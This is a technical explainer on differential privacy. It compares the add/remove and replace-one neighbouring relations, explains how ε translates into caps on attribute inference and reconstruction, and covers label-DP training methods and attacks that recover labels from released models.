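### Why ε doubles

Exchanging Alice's positive record for a negative one takes two add/remove steps: take the first record out, then put the second one in. Write $D_+$ and $D_-$ for the datasets with the positive and the negative record, and $D_0$ for the dataset without Alice. If a mechanism is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private under add/remove, applying the definition twice gives

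$$\begin{aligned}\Pr[M(D_+) \in S] &\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] + \delta \\ &\le e^{\varepsilon}\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_-) \in S] + \delta\big) + \delta \\ &= e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_-) \in S] + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .\end{aligned}$$

The mechanism is therefore private under replace-one with at most $2\varepsilon$ and $(1 + e^{\varepsilon})\delta$. The growth of δ matters when ε is large. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the converted ε and δ are 2 and about 0.00004, which is still a useful guarantee. At ε = 8 and the same δ, they are 16 and about 0.03. For a dataset of 1,000 patients, 0.03 is thirty times one over the number of records, which is far too large for δ.

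The argument extends to any number of steps, and each step adds the same amount to ε. Near and colleagues give an example in the December 2023 draft of their guidelines, which NIST replaced with the final version in March 2025. A coffee shop defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one purchase, and an attacker wants to know whether a customer bought fewer than 30 pumpkin spice lattes or more than 200. The two possibilities are at least 172 purchases apart. At ε = 0.1 per purchase, even the smallest gap allows an output to be up to $e^{17.2}$, or about 30 million, times as likely under one possibility as under the other, which is too loose a limit to give the customer meaningful protection.

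### A sum in which the doubling is real

The factor of two is an upper limit, and a simple release can reach it. Suppose the clinic codes a negative result as −1 and a positive one as +1, then publishes the sum with Laplace noise of scale 1. Removing Alice's record moves the sum by 1, so the release has ε = 1 under add/remove. Changing her result from positive to negative moves the sum by 2, so the release has ε = 2 under replace-one.

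Now suppose an attacker knows all the other records, which add up to −741. The attacker also knows that Alice's result is positive, and thinks she is equally likely to be a patient or not. The noisy sum is centred on −740 if she is a patient and on −741 if she is not, so the attacker's best strategy is to guess "patient" when the noisy sum is above the midpoint, −740.5. This guess is wrong only when the noise exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction, which happens with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.5}$, or 30.3 per cent, so the attacker is right 69.7 per cent of the time.

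Under ε-differential privacy, no output is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely in one world as in the other, so an attacker who starts from even odds can be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time, which is 73.1 per cent at ε = 1.

A second attacker knows that Alice is a patient and wants her result, again starting from even odds. The noisy sum is now centred on −740 or −742, so the best rule is to guess by which side of −741 it falls on. The guess is wrong only if the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which has probability $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1}$, or 18.4 per cent. This attacker is therefore right 81.6 per cent of the time, well above the 73.1 per cent cap that a reader might infer from "ε = 1". The correct cap, calculated from the doubled ε, is 88.1 per cent.

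Gaussian noise gives similar results. With a standard deviation of 1, the best membership guess is correct with probability Φ(0.5), or 69.1 per cent, and the best guess of a known patient's result is correct with probability Φ(1), or 84.1 per cent.

Trained models can behave like this sum. If the clinic trains a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no predictions, the gradient of a patient's record is $(p - y)\,x$, where $x$ is the vector of known entries, $y$ is the result coded 0 or 1, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a positive result. The factor $p - y$ is negative for a positive result and positive for a negative one, so changing Alice's result reverses the direction of her gradient. If both gradients are longer than $C$, DP-SGD clips them to length $C$, and the change moves the sum of gradients by $2C$, while removing her record moves it by only $C$.

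### The same data coded 0 and 1

If the clinic codes a negative result as 0 instead of −1, the sum becomes the number of positive results, which has sensitivity 1 under both relations. Laplace noise of scale 1 then gives ε = 1 under both. The attacker who wants a known patient's result is now right 69.7 per cent of the time, the same as the membership attacker who knows that Alice's result is positive. If her result is negative, the membership attacker learns nothing from the count about whether she is a patient, because a negative record adds zero.

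Kifer and colleagues make a similar point with a noisy count of cancer patients. Changing a record alters the output distribution only if it changes whether the record is a cancer record. They treat a healthy patient and an absent one alike in a randomised yes/no release about one person.

Changing a person's record can also shift the published statistics between one and two times as far as removing it. Suppose the clinic publishes the numbers of positive and negative results, each with separate Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Removing Alice changes one count by 1. Changing her result lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the pair of counts moves a distance of $\sqrt{2}$. The best guess of her result is then right 76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for the best guess of whether she is in the data.

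For a single sum, the gap between the two sensitivities depends on where zero lies relative to the possible values. Under add/remove, the sensitivity is the farthest one person's value can be from zero. Under replace-one, it is the largest possible value minus the smallest, which stays the same if the clinic shifts all the values by the same amount. A sum of ages from 0 to 100 has sensitivity 100 under both relations. If the clinic first subtracts 50 from each age, the sensitivity falls to 50 under add/remove but remains 100 under replace-one.

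Anyone who knows that the clinic has 1,000 patients can add 1,000 to the −1/+1 sum and halve the result to get the number of positives with Laplace noise of scale 0.5. They would learn just as much about Alice's result if the clinic published that count directly with the same noise. But under add/remove, the sum has ε = 1 and the count has ε = 2, while under replace-one both have ε = 2. The replace-one ε is therefore the one to compare when the threat is attribute inference against a known patient.

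### Why a replace-one accountant gives a smaller figure

The general conversion works for any mechanism because it doesn't use any details of the mechanism. It assumes the worst case, in which the output that reveals the most about removing Alice's record also reveals the most about adding the other record. This is true of the −1/+1 sum with Laplace noise, where any published figure of −740 or more is maximally revealing at both steps. For many other mechanisms the assumption is too pessimistic.

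In DP-SGD, the privacy loss from replacing a record can be less than twice the loss from removing one, because each training step uses only a random batch of records. Suppose Alice's record enters a batch with probability 1 per cent, and her gradient points in the opposite direction to that of the replacement record. An output far out in the direction of Alice's gradient is strong evidence that the dataset contains her record rather than no record in its place. But it hardly helps distinguish no record from the replacement, because the replacement would have been missing from that batch 99 per cent of the time. The second comparison therefore adds at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the log-likelihood ratio. These additions build up over thousands of steps, but an accountant that directly compares the dataset containing Alice's record with the one containing the replacement measures their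 actual effect.

Pradhan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the replace-one figure directly when the algorithm allows it. They adapted a Microsoft privacy accountant to do this and published the code. Over 500 training steps at δ = 0.00001, the adapted accountant gave a smaller ε than the general conversion.

Releasing the −1/+1 sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 gives ε ≈ 4.4 under add/remove at δ = 0.00001. Under replace-one, the sum can change by 2, and applying the Gaussian noise formula directly to that change gives ε ≈ 10.0 at the same δ. The general conversion gives ε ≈ 11 at that δ. Doubling 4.4 without changing δ gives 8.8, which is too low because the true δ at ε = 8.8 is about 0.00012, roughly twelve times the stated value.

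Privacy accounting must match the way the training code forms its batches, as well as the neighbouring relation. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (2025) studies a method that includes each record in the batch with a fixed probability and, if more than $B$ records are included, keeps a random $B$ of them. If Alice's record is removed from an over-full batch, another record takes its place, so the sum of clipped gradients can move by $2C$ even under add/remove.

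### No conversion in the other direction

A guarantee under add/remove always implies a weaker one under replace-one, but a guarantee under replace-one need not imply one under add/remove. For example, a mechanism that publishes only the exact number of patients has an ε of 0 under replace-one, because neighbouring datasets have the same size and so produce the same output. Under add/remove, the mechanism could publish 1,000 for one dataset and 999 for its neighbour. No finite ε allows this unless δ is 1, and a guarantee with a δ of 1 provides no protection.

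The table compares the releases for attackers who know all the other records and start from even odds. In the membership column, the attacker also knows that Alice's result is positive. The ε values for Gaussian noise are for δ = 0.00001.

| Release | ε, add/remove | ε, replace-one | Presence guessed correctly | Known patient's result guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/+1 sum, Laplace noise of scale 1 | 1 | 2 | 69.7% | 81.6% |
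| −1/+1 sum, Gaussian noise of scale 1 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 0/1 count, Laplace noise of scale 1 | 1 | 1 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| 0/1 count, Gaussian noise of scale 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Exact number of patients | none | 0 | 100% | 50% |

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite claim in its preliminaries, that replace-one is strictly stronger than add/remove and implies it with the same parameters. The exact patient count is a counterexample under the ordinary definitions, which the paper gives just before this claim.

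The claim does hold for feature DP, a different definition that the paper introduces later, in which part of each record is public. Publishing that part for every record reveals how many records there are, so the ordinary add/remove definition cannot work. Feature DP replaces the dataset without Alice with a simulator, a hypothetical procedure that receives everyone else's full records and the public part of hers. A mechanism satisfies the definition if some simulator can produce nearly the same distribution of outputs as the mechanism.

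Under this definition, replace-one does imply the add/remove version. The simulator can invent a record with the same public part as Alice's, add it to the others and run the mechanism. The resulting dataset differs from the real one only in the private part of one record, so the replace-one guarantee covers the pair. Releasing the exact patient count also satisfies the definition, because the simulator can count the other 999 patients and add one. The add/remove version therefore does not hide the size of the dataset, despite its name.

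The zero-out relation is a similar compromise. It hides whether the clinic used Alice's data but lets the clinic publish the number of records, counting blank ones. A replace-one guarantee that allows a blank record as a replacement also covers zero-out at the same ε. For the −1/+1 sum, blanking a record changes the total by 1, so zero-out gives ε = 1, the same as add/remove.

### What libraries and official guidance assume

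Most people who train a private model use their software's default neighbour relation, which is add/remove in Opacus and most other libraries. Pradhan and colleagues warn that someone who uses these libraries to protect labels or other attributes may overestimate the protection. They attacked trained models and measured more leakage than the add/remove figure allows.

Both main accountants in Google's dp-accounting library also use add/remove by default, but the user can select another relation when creating an accountant. The library's index lists REPLACE_ONE and REPLACE_SPECIAL, the latter corresponding to zero-out. Flower's *Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting*, part of a framework for training one model across many devices or institutions, offers add/remove and replace-one as named settings. Its neighbouring datasets differ in one client, meaning everything held on one phone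 or by one hospital. Selecting replace-one is therefore often a small code change, but the user has to know the option exists.

The glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, treats both relations as variants of the "unit of privacy" and does not recommend one over the other.

The 2023 draft by Near and colleagues offers a practical way to decide. They write that the unit of privacy is in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε. They suggest writing down the two situations an attacker would like to tell apart, working out the dataset for each, and checking whether the two datasets are neighbours. For the clinic, "Alice tested positive" and "Alice tested negative" give datasets that are neighbours under replace-one but two steps apart under add/remove. The draft warns that differential privacy does not prevent an attacker from distinguishing situations that the unit of privacy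 fails to capture. This is a little too strong for situations two steps apart, because the guarantee still applies with ε doubled.

### When a report leaves the relation out

Suppose a supplier tells the clinic that its model has "ε = 8, δ = 0.00001" but doesn't state the neighbouring relation. If the supplier used a library's default, these values are for add/remove. A reader who cares about test results needs a replace-one guarantee and can only use the general conversion, which gives ε = 16 and δ ≈ 0.03. The actual replace-one guarantee may be much better, but nobody can calculate it from ε and δ alone.

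A registry of patients with one disease might report ε = 1 under replace-one and publish its exact size every week. The contents of each record are then well protected, but there may be no protection for the fact that a new patient has joined, which reveals that the patient has the disease.

The choice of neighbours also makes suppliers harder to compare. One supplier could release the −1/+1 sum and report ε = 1 under add/remove, while another releases the same sum with the same noise and reports ε = 2 under replace-one. A buyer who picks the smaller ε gets no extra privacy.

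A report should state the neighbouring relation alongside ε and δ, define what counts as one record, and list any exact figures, such as the number of patients, that the organisation has published or plans to publish. For a model trained with DP-SGD, it should also give the noise scale, the batch method, the probability that a record enters a batch and the number of steps. With those settings, a reader can run a privacy accountant under whichever relation matches the threat.

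## Turning ε into a limit on the attacker's success

Even with the right neighbouring relation, the clinic's director cannot tell from ε = 1 alone how likely an attacker is to work out Alice's test result. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits the ratio between the probabilities of one output in two worlds, and neither of those is the probability of a correct guess. The attacker's chance of success also depends on how easy the secret was to guess beforehand. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) combines this baseline with the guarantee in one formula that caps the attacker's success.

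### One formula for three attacks

The attacker in this model knows how the mechanism works, has every record except Alice's, and knows how likely each possible version of her record is. After seeing the output, the attacker tries attribute inference, reconstruction or singling out. Reconstruction succeeds if the attacker produces a whole record within a chosen distance of the real one.

Singling out means giving a description that fits Alice's record and none of the others, such as "a 47-year-old beekeeper who tested positive". The term comes from European data protection law, and Cohen and Nissim gave it a mathematical definition in 2020. Their attacker knows only the population and wins by describing exactly one person in the data, whoever that is. Luck plays a large part in this version, since among 1,000 patients, a description that fits one person in 5,000 singles someone out about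 16 per cent of the time. Kulynych and colleagues fix Alice as the target and require that the description fit at most a share $w$ of the records she might have. Without that limit, the attacker could always win with "not one of the other 999 patients". Singling out is a necessary step towards putting a name to the record, but does not itself do so.

Each attack has a baseline $b$. For attribute inference it is the probability of the most likely value, for reconstruction the chance that the best single guess is close enough, and for singling out at most $w$. If the mechanism satisfies $f$-differential privacy under either add/remove or replace-one, then for all three attacks

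$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le 1 - f(b).$$

For a guarantee stated as a single pair (ε, δ), the cap is

$$\min\left\{\, e^{\varepsilon} b + \delta,\;\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - b - \delta),\;\; 1 \,\right\}.$$

### Why the bound holds

The proof derives the cap in three steps. It starts from an equivalent form of the guarantee, in which the probability of any event on one dataset is at most $1 - f(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the same event on a neighbouring dataset.

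1. Fix Alice's record, and let the event be "the attacker's answer is right". The attacker works only from the output, so by post-processing the guarantee covers the answer too. The chance of a right answer in the real run is therefore at most $1 - f(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer when the mechanism runs on the other 999 records alone.
2. Average over all the records Alice might have. The curve $1 - f$ bends downwards, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average (Jensen's inequality).
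3. In the run without Alice, the output contains nothing about her record. The attacker's average success there cannot exceed that of the best fixed guess, which is the baseline. Because $1 - f$ never falls as $p$ grows, putting the baseline in place of $p$ can only raise the limit.

For replace-one, the comparison run uses an arbitrary fixed record in Alice's place, and the other steps stay the same.

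### Caps at ε = 1

If the secret is a diagnosis with 100 equally likely codes, the baseline is 1 per cent, and at ε = 1 with δ = 0 the cap is $e$ times that, or 2.7 per cent. For a yes/no result with even odds, the baseline is 50 per cent, and the same multiplication gives 136 per cent, which is above 100 per cent and so sets no limit. In this case the limit comes from the other part of the formula, which says the chance of a wrong answer can shrink by at most a factor of $e$, from 50 to 18.4 per cent. The attacker is therefore right at most 81.6 per cent of the time.

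Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, criticise an earlier bound on reconstruction for exactly this problem: it consisted of the multiplication alone. They prove a cap for replace-one with δ = 0 and $m$ equally likely values:

$$\min\left\{\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{m},\;\; \frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right\}.$$

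| Equally likely values | Baseline | Cap at ε = 1, either relation | Cap at ε = 1, replace-one only | Cap at ε = 8, either relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 81.6% | 73.1% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 68.0% | 59.7% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 27.2% | 27.2% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.7% | 2.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

An ε of 8 guarantees almost nothing about a test result, but it still meaningfully protects a secret with a million possible values, even against an attacker who knows every other record. For secrets that hard to guess, δ can matter more than ε. If Alice's secret is a random nine-digit number, ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 cap the attacker's chance of guessing it at 0.0013 per cent, and most of that comes from δ.

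### A limit for every baseline

Sometimes nobody can say what the attacker already knows. Kulynych and colleagues then take the largest gap between the cap and the baseline:

$$\text{advantage} \le \eta = \max_{b}\,\big(1 - f(b) - b\big).$$

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, η is 0.46. The attacker can gain most when the baseline is 26.9 per cent, from which their success rate can rise to 73.1 per cent. Salem and colleagues cite the same number as a limit on membership advantage, but here it also applies to attribute inference, reconstruction and singling out. η is easy to compute for a trained model, because it is the δ that a privacy accountant gives at ε = 0.

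A single number for all baselines is necessarily a loose limit when the baseline is very low or very high. With a baseline of 1 per cent, adding 46 points gives 47 per cent, while the cap for that baseline is 2.7 per cent. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) describes the same weakness in bounds used across statistics and machine learning. One worst-case gap between two averages gives little information when the average is close to 0 or 1, and a curve is much more informative.

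Whoever computes the cap should use the mechanism's whole trade-off function if possible, because a single (ε, δ) pair can give a much looser cap. For the noisy count of positive results with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, an accountant reports ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. That pair alone gives an η of more than 97 points and a cap of about 80 per cent for a 1 per cent baseline, while the exact trade-off function gives 38 points and 9.2 per cent. Kulynych and colleagues explain how to get this function for DP-SGD from modern accountants, and their Python package, riskcal, does the calculation.

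### When "no" is almost always right

Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 10,000, and an attacker tries to guess whether Alice has it. The correct baseline is 99.99 per cent, because an attacker who always answers "no" is right that often without looking at any data. Using 0.01 per cent as the baseline instead gives a cap of 0.027 per cent at ε = 1, which is far below what that attacker already achieves. The correct baseline leaves room for a gain of only 0.01 percentage points, so even an attacker who read the diagnosis straight from Alice's file would seem to have gained almost nothing.

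The clinic's test has a milder form of the problem. Its baseline is 87 per cent, and the general formula caps the attacker's success at 95.2 per cent when ε = 1. Kulynych and colleagues prove a sharper bound for two possible records under replace-one, which here is exactly 87 per cent. No output can multiply the odds of a positive result by more than $e$, so the odds start at 13 to 87 and can reach at most about 41 to 100. "Negative" therefore remains the better guess whatever the clinic publishes.

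The attacker's suspicion can still grow from 13 to 29 per cent, which might be enough for an insurer to act on. Accuracy does not capture this increase. For rare conditions, the trade-off function is more informative. Under replace-one with ε = 1, if an attacker's rule would classify a healthy Alice as sick 1 per cent of the time, it can correctly classify a sick Alice at most 2.7 per cent of the time. If 1 person in 10,000 has the condition, at most about 3 in 10,000 people classified as sick actually have it.

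### Two papers that seem to disagree

The theorem covers attribute inference under add/remove adjacency, but Pradhan and colleagues argue that add/remove accounting overstates the protection of attributes. Both claims are correct because they concern different questions about the same ε.

For a yes/no result with even odds and ε = 1, the attacker's success rate is at most 81.6 per cent under add/remove and 73.1 per cent under replace-one. Reading an add/remove ε as a replace-one ε therefore gives a limit of 73.1 per cent, which is too low. Pradhan and colleagues object that add/remove does not protect a known participant's data "at the level indicated by the privacy parameters".

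The looser cap is the correct one, because the attack on the −1/+1 sum with Laplace noise reaches it exactly. Kulynych and colleagues conjecture that their bound holds with equality in some non-trivial setting, and this sum is such a setting.

A reader with an add/remove guarantee should therefore apply the theorem to it directly. Converting to replace-one first, with ε = 2, gives valid but needlessly loose caps of 88.1 per cent instead of 81.6 for the yes/no result, and 7.4 per cent instead of 2.7 for the 100 diagnosis codes. The choice of relation matters most for secrets with few possible values. At ε = 1, the two caps in the table are equal for secrets with five or more possible values. Pradhan and colleagues tested the case where the caps differ, with an attacker who must decide between two candidate records.

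### The 2020 census

Kulynych and colleagues apply their bound to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6 at δ = $10^{-10}$. They compare three ways of calculating how far an attribute inference attack could rise above its baseline:

| Method | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|
| Standard formula from ε and δ | over 99 percentage points |
| Rényi differential privacy, which summarises the privacy loss by averages | 73 points |
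| Trade-off function | 52 points |

The noise is the same in all three rows, and only the arithmetic improves. An advantage of 52 points is still large, since it would let an attacker go from being right about 24 per cent of the time to about 76 per cent. But that is for the worst baseline and an attacker who already has everyone else's census record. For a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues report an advantage below 0.001 points. That figure is low in large part because the condition is rare, as explained above, so it is weak evidence that the noise protects the people who have it.

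The curve behind the 52 points comes from a 2024 analysis of the census. Su, Su and Wang (2026) write in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* that this analysis, which was their own, made two simplifications. It used add/remove neighbours, although the Bureau uses replacement, and it treated the noise as equally strong across the published tables. The theorem accepts an add/remove curve, so the first simplification does not invalidate a limit on guessing people's answers, but the curve is not a replace-one guarantee.

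Su and colleagues have since done the calculation for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, one of the main census products, without either simplification. They found that the Bureau could have cut the variance of its noise by 15 to 25 per cent and kept the same guarantee. The calculation takes half an hour of processor time for each allocation of the privacy budget, compared with about 1,000 hours for the earlier method.

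### Less noise for the same risk

A tighter cap is also useful before a release, because it shows how little noise is enough. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using several noise levels with ε between 1.45 and 3.95 under add/remove. They wanted the released model to raise an attacker's chance of reconstructing a training record by at most 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline chance.

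Under the Rényi analysis, meeting this target took so much noise that the model's accuracy was 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Under the trade-off analysis, about 20 per cent less noise was enough, and accuracy rose to 70 per cent. In a similar test on CIFAR-10 images, with a target of 25 points, switching to the trade-off analysis raised accuracy from 65 to 68 per cent.

The same effect appears in a system that answers statistical queries. Suppose each answer has Laplace noise calibrated to ε = 0.2, and the attacker's success rate may rise at most 20 percentage points above a 10 per cent baseline. The default accounting in an existing software framework then allows 5 queries, while the trade-off analysis allows 15.

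This lets an organisation that sets its target as a limit on the attacker's success probability add less noise, but it doesn't make a given amount of noise more protective. An organisation that must meet a fixed ε, for example because a contract specifies it, needs as much noise as before.

### Attackers who know less

Hardly any real attacker knows 999 of the clinic's 1,000 records. Kulynych and colleagues assume an attacker who does because a limit on this attacker's success also holds for weaker attackers, including those who have planted records of their own in the data. However, the limit can be far above what a realistic attacker could achieve.

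Knowing the other patients' records makes it easier to infer Alice's result from the noisy count of positive results. Suppose the attacker initially thinks Alice is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the count has Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. An attacker who knows all the other records is right 69.1 per cent of the time. If the attacker knows only that each of the other 999 patients has a 13 per cent chance of being positive, the number of positives among them varies with a standard deviation of about 10.6, which hides Alice's contribution far better than the noise does. The attacker is then right about 52 per cent of the time, and would be even if the clinic published the exact count.

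In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) define privacy against an attacker who knows a group of $2n$ people from which the $n$ members were drawn at random, but is not sure whether any particular person is a member. They study the exponential mechanism, which picks an output from a list and favours those that fit the data well. At ε = 7.5, an attacker who knows all the other records could in theory recognise a member more than 99.9 per cent of the time. For certain groups of people, the less informed attacker cannot do so more than 52.5 per cent of the time.

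That helps explain why companies run systems with ε of 7 or more and still see membership attacks fail. But this protection depends on the group and the mechanism, and it disappears if the attacker learns more. Lowy and colleagues also show that a mechanism can satisfy their definition without being differentially private for any finite ε. Not knowing the other records also hinders the attacker less when the clinic publishes a lot. The attack in OpenDP's worked example needed only a long list of exact averages.

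The attacker's goal also matters. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) reviews attacks on artificial records that imitate real ones. With two of the generators, membership attacks kept getting stronger up to ε = 1,000, while reconstruction attacks stopped improving early. Membership is a single yes or no, but reconstruction requires getting many entries right together, and the artificial records do not preserve enough structure for that. The review describes this ceiling as "measured, not promised", meaning that it was observed in experiments and is not guaranteed. A differentially private mechanism can already reveal a yes/no answer with 90 per cent accuracy at ε = 2.2.

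### Choosing the baseline

Since the cap depends on the baseline, an organisation can make a release look safe by choosing a low baseline. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a baseline set too low would turn their method into "privacy theater". If a hospital releases a model at ε = 1 and treats Alice's diagnosis as one of 100 equally likely codes, it can report a cap of 2.7 per cent. If her age, job and postcode narrow the diagnosis to two equally likely codes, the cap for the same release is 81.6 per cent. Anything a mechanism deliberately leaves public raises the baseline in the same way.

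They suggest two kinds of attacker, taken from guidance on releasing medical data. A "marketer" has no particular person in mind and guesses from how common a condition is in the population. A "journalist" looks up a chosen person and guesses from that person's demographics. For a public release, where the attacker could be anyone, they recommend the limit that holds for every baseline.

The baseline for Alice must also include what can be learned from the other records. If the other 999 records make it clear that beekeepers usually test positive, the attacker in the theorem already knows this. A clinic that uses a national average as its baseline may find that attackers exceed the cap even though the mechanism works correctly. Those attackers learned a fact about beekeepers from the release, and the theorem does not limit that.

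Guerra-Balboa and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using the same attack's success on outsiders as the baseline, much as Yeom and colleagues do. Kulynych and colleagues prove that, under replace-one, their formula also holds with this baseline. If an attack succeeds on 10 per cent of outsiders, at ε = 1 it can succeed on at most 27 per cent of members.

The baseline also matters when testing a release. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that a high reconstruction rate may mostly reflect how the test is set up. For example, a blind guess between two candidate records succeeds half the time.

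Kulynych and colleagues also warn that the cap applies only to whatever unit counts as one record. Developers who train language models on web text often cannot tell which documents concern the same person, so they protect single documents. At ε = 1 per document, an attacker's chance of guessing a diagnosis with 100 equally likely codes is capped at 2.7 per cent if the diagnosis appears in one document. If it appears in three, the guarantee for all of them together is only ε = 3, and the cap rises to 20 per cent. With five, it rises to over 99 per cent.

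## Protecting only the label

Label DP is for data in which only the label, the value a model learns to predict, is secret. An advertising company, for example, already knows which advert it showed on which page, but whether the viewer clicked is private. Neighbouring datasets under label DP contain the same people with the same features and differ only in one record's label. In the clinic's case the label is the test result, so ε limits how much the released model can depend on whether Alice's result is recorded as "positive" or "negative". Everything else in her record may leak in full, so label DP need not hide that she is a patient. For the same reason, Mahloujifar and colleagues treat it as a special case of feature DP.

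*Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) lists three typical uses. In advertising, the purchase is private. Streaming services know what a customer watched but treat the rating as private. Surveys may treat age and gender as harmless but income as sensitive. A newer use is training language models on human preferences, where the private label is which of two answers a person preferred. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) analyses training on preferences with noise added.

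Labels also merit separate protection for technical reasons. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, note that models memorise labels more readily than other entries, because labels affect the training error most directly. Developers can also drop a sensitive feature and accept a less accurate model, but they need test results to train a model that predicts them.

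### Randomised response

The oldest method is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 to get honest answers in surveys. Each label is replaced at random before anyone uses it. With $K$ possible labels, the method reports the true label $y$ with probability

$$\Pr[\tilde y = y] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1},$$

and each of the other labels with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1)$. The two probabilities differ by a factor of exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the method satisfies label DP with δ = 0. For a yes/no label at ε = 1, it keeps the true answer 73.1 per cent of the time and flips it 26.9 per cent of the time.

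The clinic would do this once per patient and then train on the noisy results. Post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee, so the clinic can use any ordinary training software without clipping gradients or adding noise at each step.

Randomised response adds a lot of noise. With 130 positives among 1,000 patients, randomised response at ε = 1 records about 329 positives, about 234 of them false. Anyone who knows the flipping probability can correct the total by subtracting 269 and dividing by 0.462, but the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 30. Laplace noise added directly to the true count, at the same ε, has a standard deviation of 1.4. Randomised response needs more noise because it protects each patient's result even from whoever trains the model.

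At the same ε, randomised response changes more labels when there are more classes. With ten classes at ε = 1, it leaves only 23.2 per cent of labels unchanged. *XMix* (2026), a method for learning from very noisy labels, states that randomised response is equivalent to replacing a fixed share of the labels with uniformly random ones. In this example, that share is 85 per cent.

### Training methods that keep more of the signal

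Ghazi and colleagues reduce the noise by using what is already known about each person. Suppose there are ten possible diagnoses and a patient's age and occupation make two of them 45 per cent likely each. Their method, randomised response with a prior, randomises only between those two. If the true diagnosis is one of the other eight, it reports one of the two at random. At ε = 1 the reported diagnosis is then right 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.2 per cent when randomising over all ten. The method chooses how many diagnoses to include so that a correct report is as likely as possible, and Ghazi and colleagues prove that no other method with the same ε makes a correct report more likely.

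The prior can come from public data or from training itself. In the two-stage version, the developer splits the records into two groups, trains a model on the first group with plain randomised response, and uses that model's predictions as the prior for the second group. The method randomises each label only once, so the total guarantee is still ε.

On CIFAR-10, the two-stage method reached 63.7 per cent accuracy at ε = 1 and 92.2 per cent at ε = 3, compared with 95.0 per cent without privacy. The best DP-SGD result that Ghazi and colleagues list at ε = 8 was 73 per cent. The comparison favours label DP because DP-SGD also protected the images, used simpler networks and measured ε under add/remove adjacency.

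A strong prior can also make the output independent of the true label. At the clinic, where 87 per cent of results are negative, a shortlist containing only "negative" is right 87 per cent of the time, while randomising between both results is right 73.1 per cent of the time at ε = 1. The method therefore records every patient as negative, and with that prior it does so for any ε below 1.9. *BlockRR* (Liu and Ding, 2026) criticises the method for discarding rare labels in this way, and proposes putting common and rare labels in separate blocks with different randomisation rules. This alternative gave a better balance between overall accuracy and average accuracy per class on two unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 at ε of 3 or less. From ε = 4 it becomes plain randomised response.

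PATE-FM trains several "teacher" models, each on all the images but only its own share of the labels. It adds noise to the teachers' votes on labels and trains a "student" model on the result. ALIBI adds Laplace noise to the labels, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original labels.

Protecting only the label does not always give a better model than protecting the features too. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022), DP-SGD, which protects both, beat label-only randomised response at small ε and lost to it at large ε. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation. It proves that giving up protection for the features greatly speeds up learning when noise is added to each person's data separately, but improves the error only by a constant factor when a trusted party holds the raw data. A clinic that already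 holds its patients' results is such a party, so it may gain little by leaving the features unprotected.

### Reading the labels off the model

Label DP assumes that the attacker knows the features. Once the clinic releases its model, the attacker can enter each patient's age, postcode and occupation and read off the predicted result. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, call this the simple prediction attack. The share of labels it recovers equals the model's accuracy on its training data.

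They ran it on models trained with label DP. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with the image's class as the secret label.

| Training method | Test accuracy, ε = 1 | Labels recovered, ε = 1 | Test accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Labels recovered, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 61.5 | 61.9 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| Randomised response, prior from out-of-domain data | 89.5 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
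| PATE-FM | 92.4 | 92.1 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| ALIBI | 67.5 | 69.6 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

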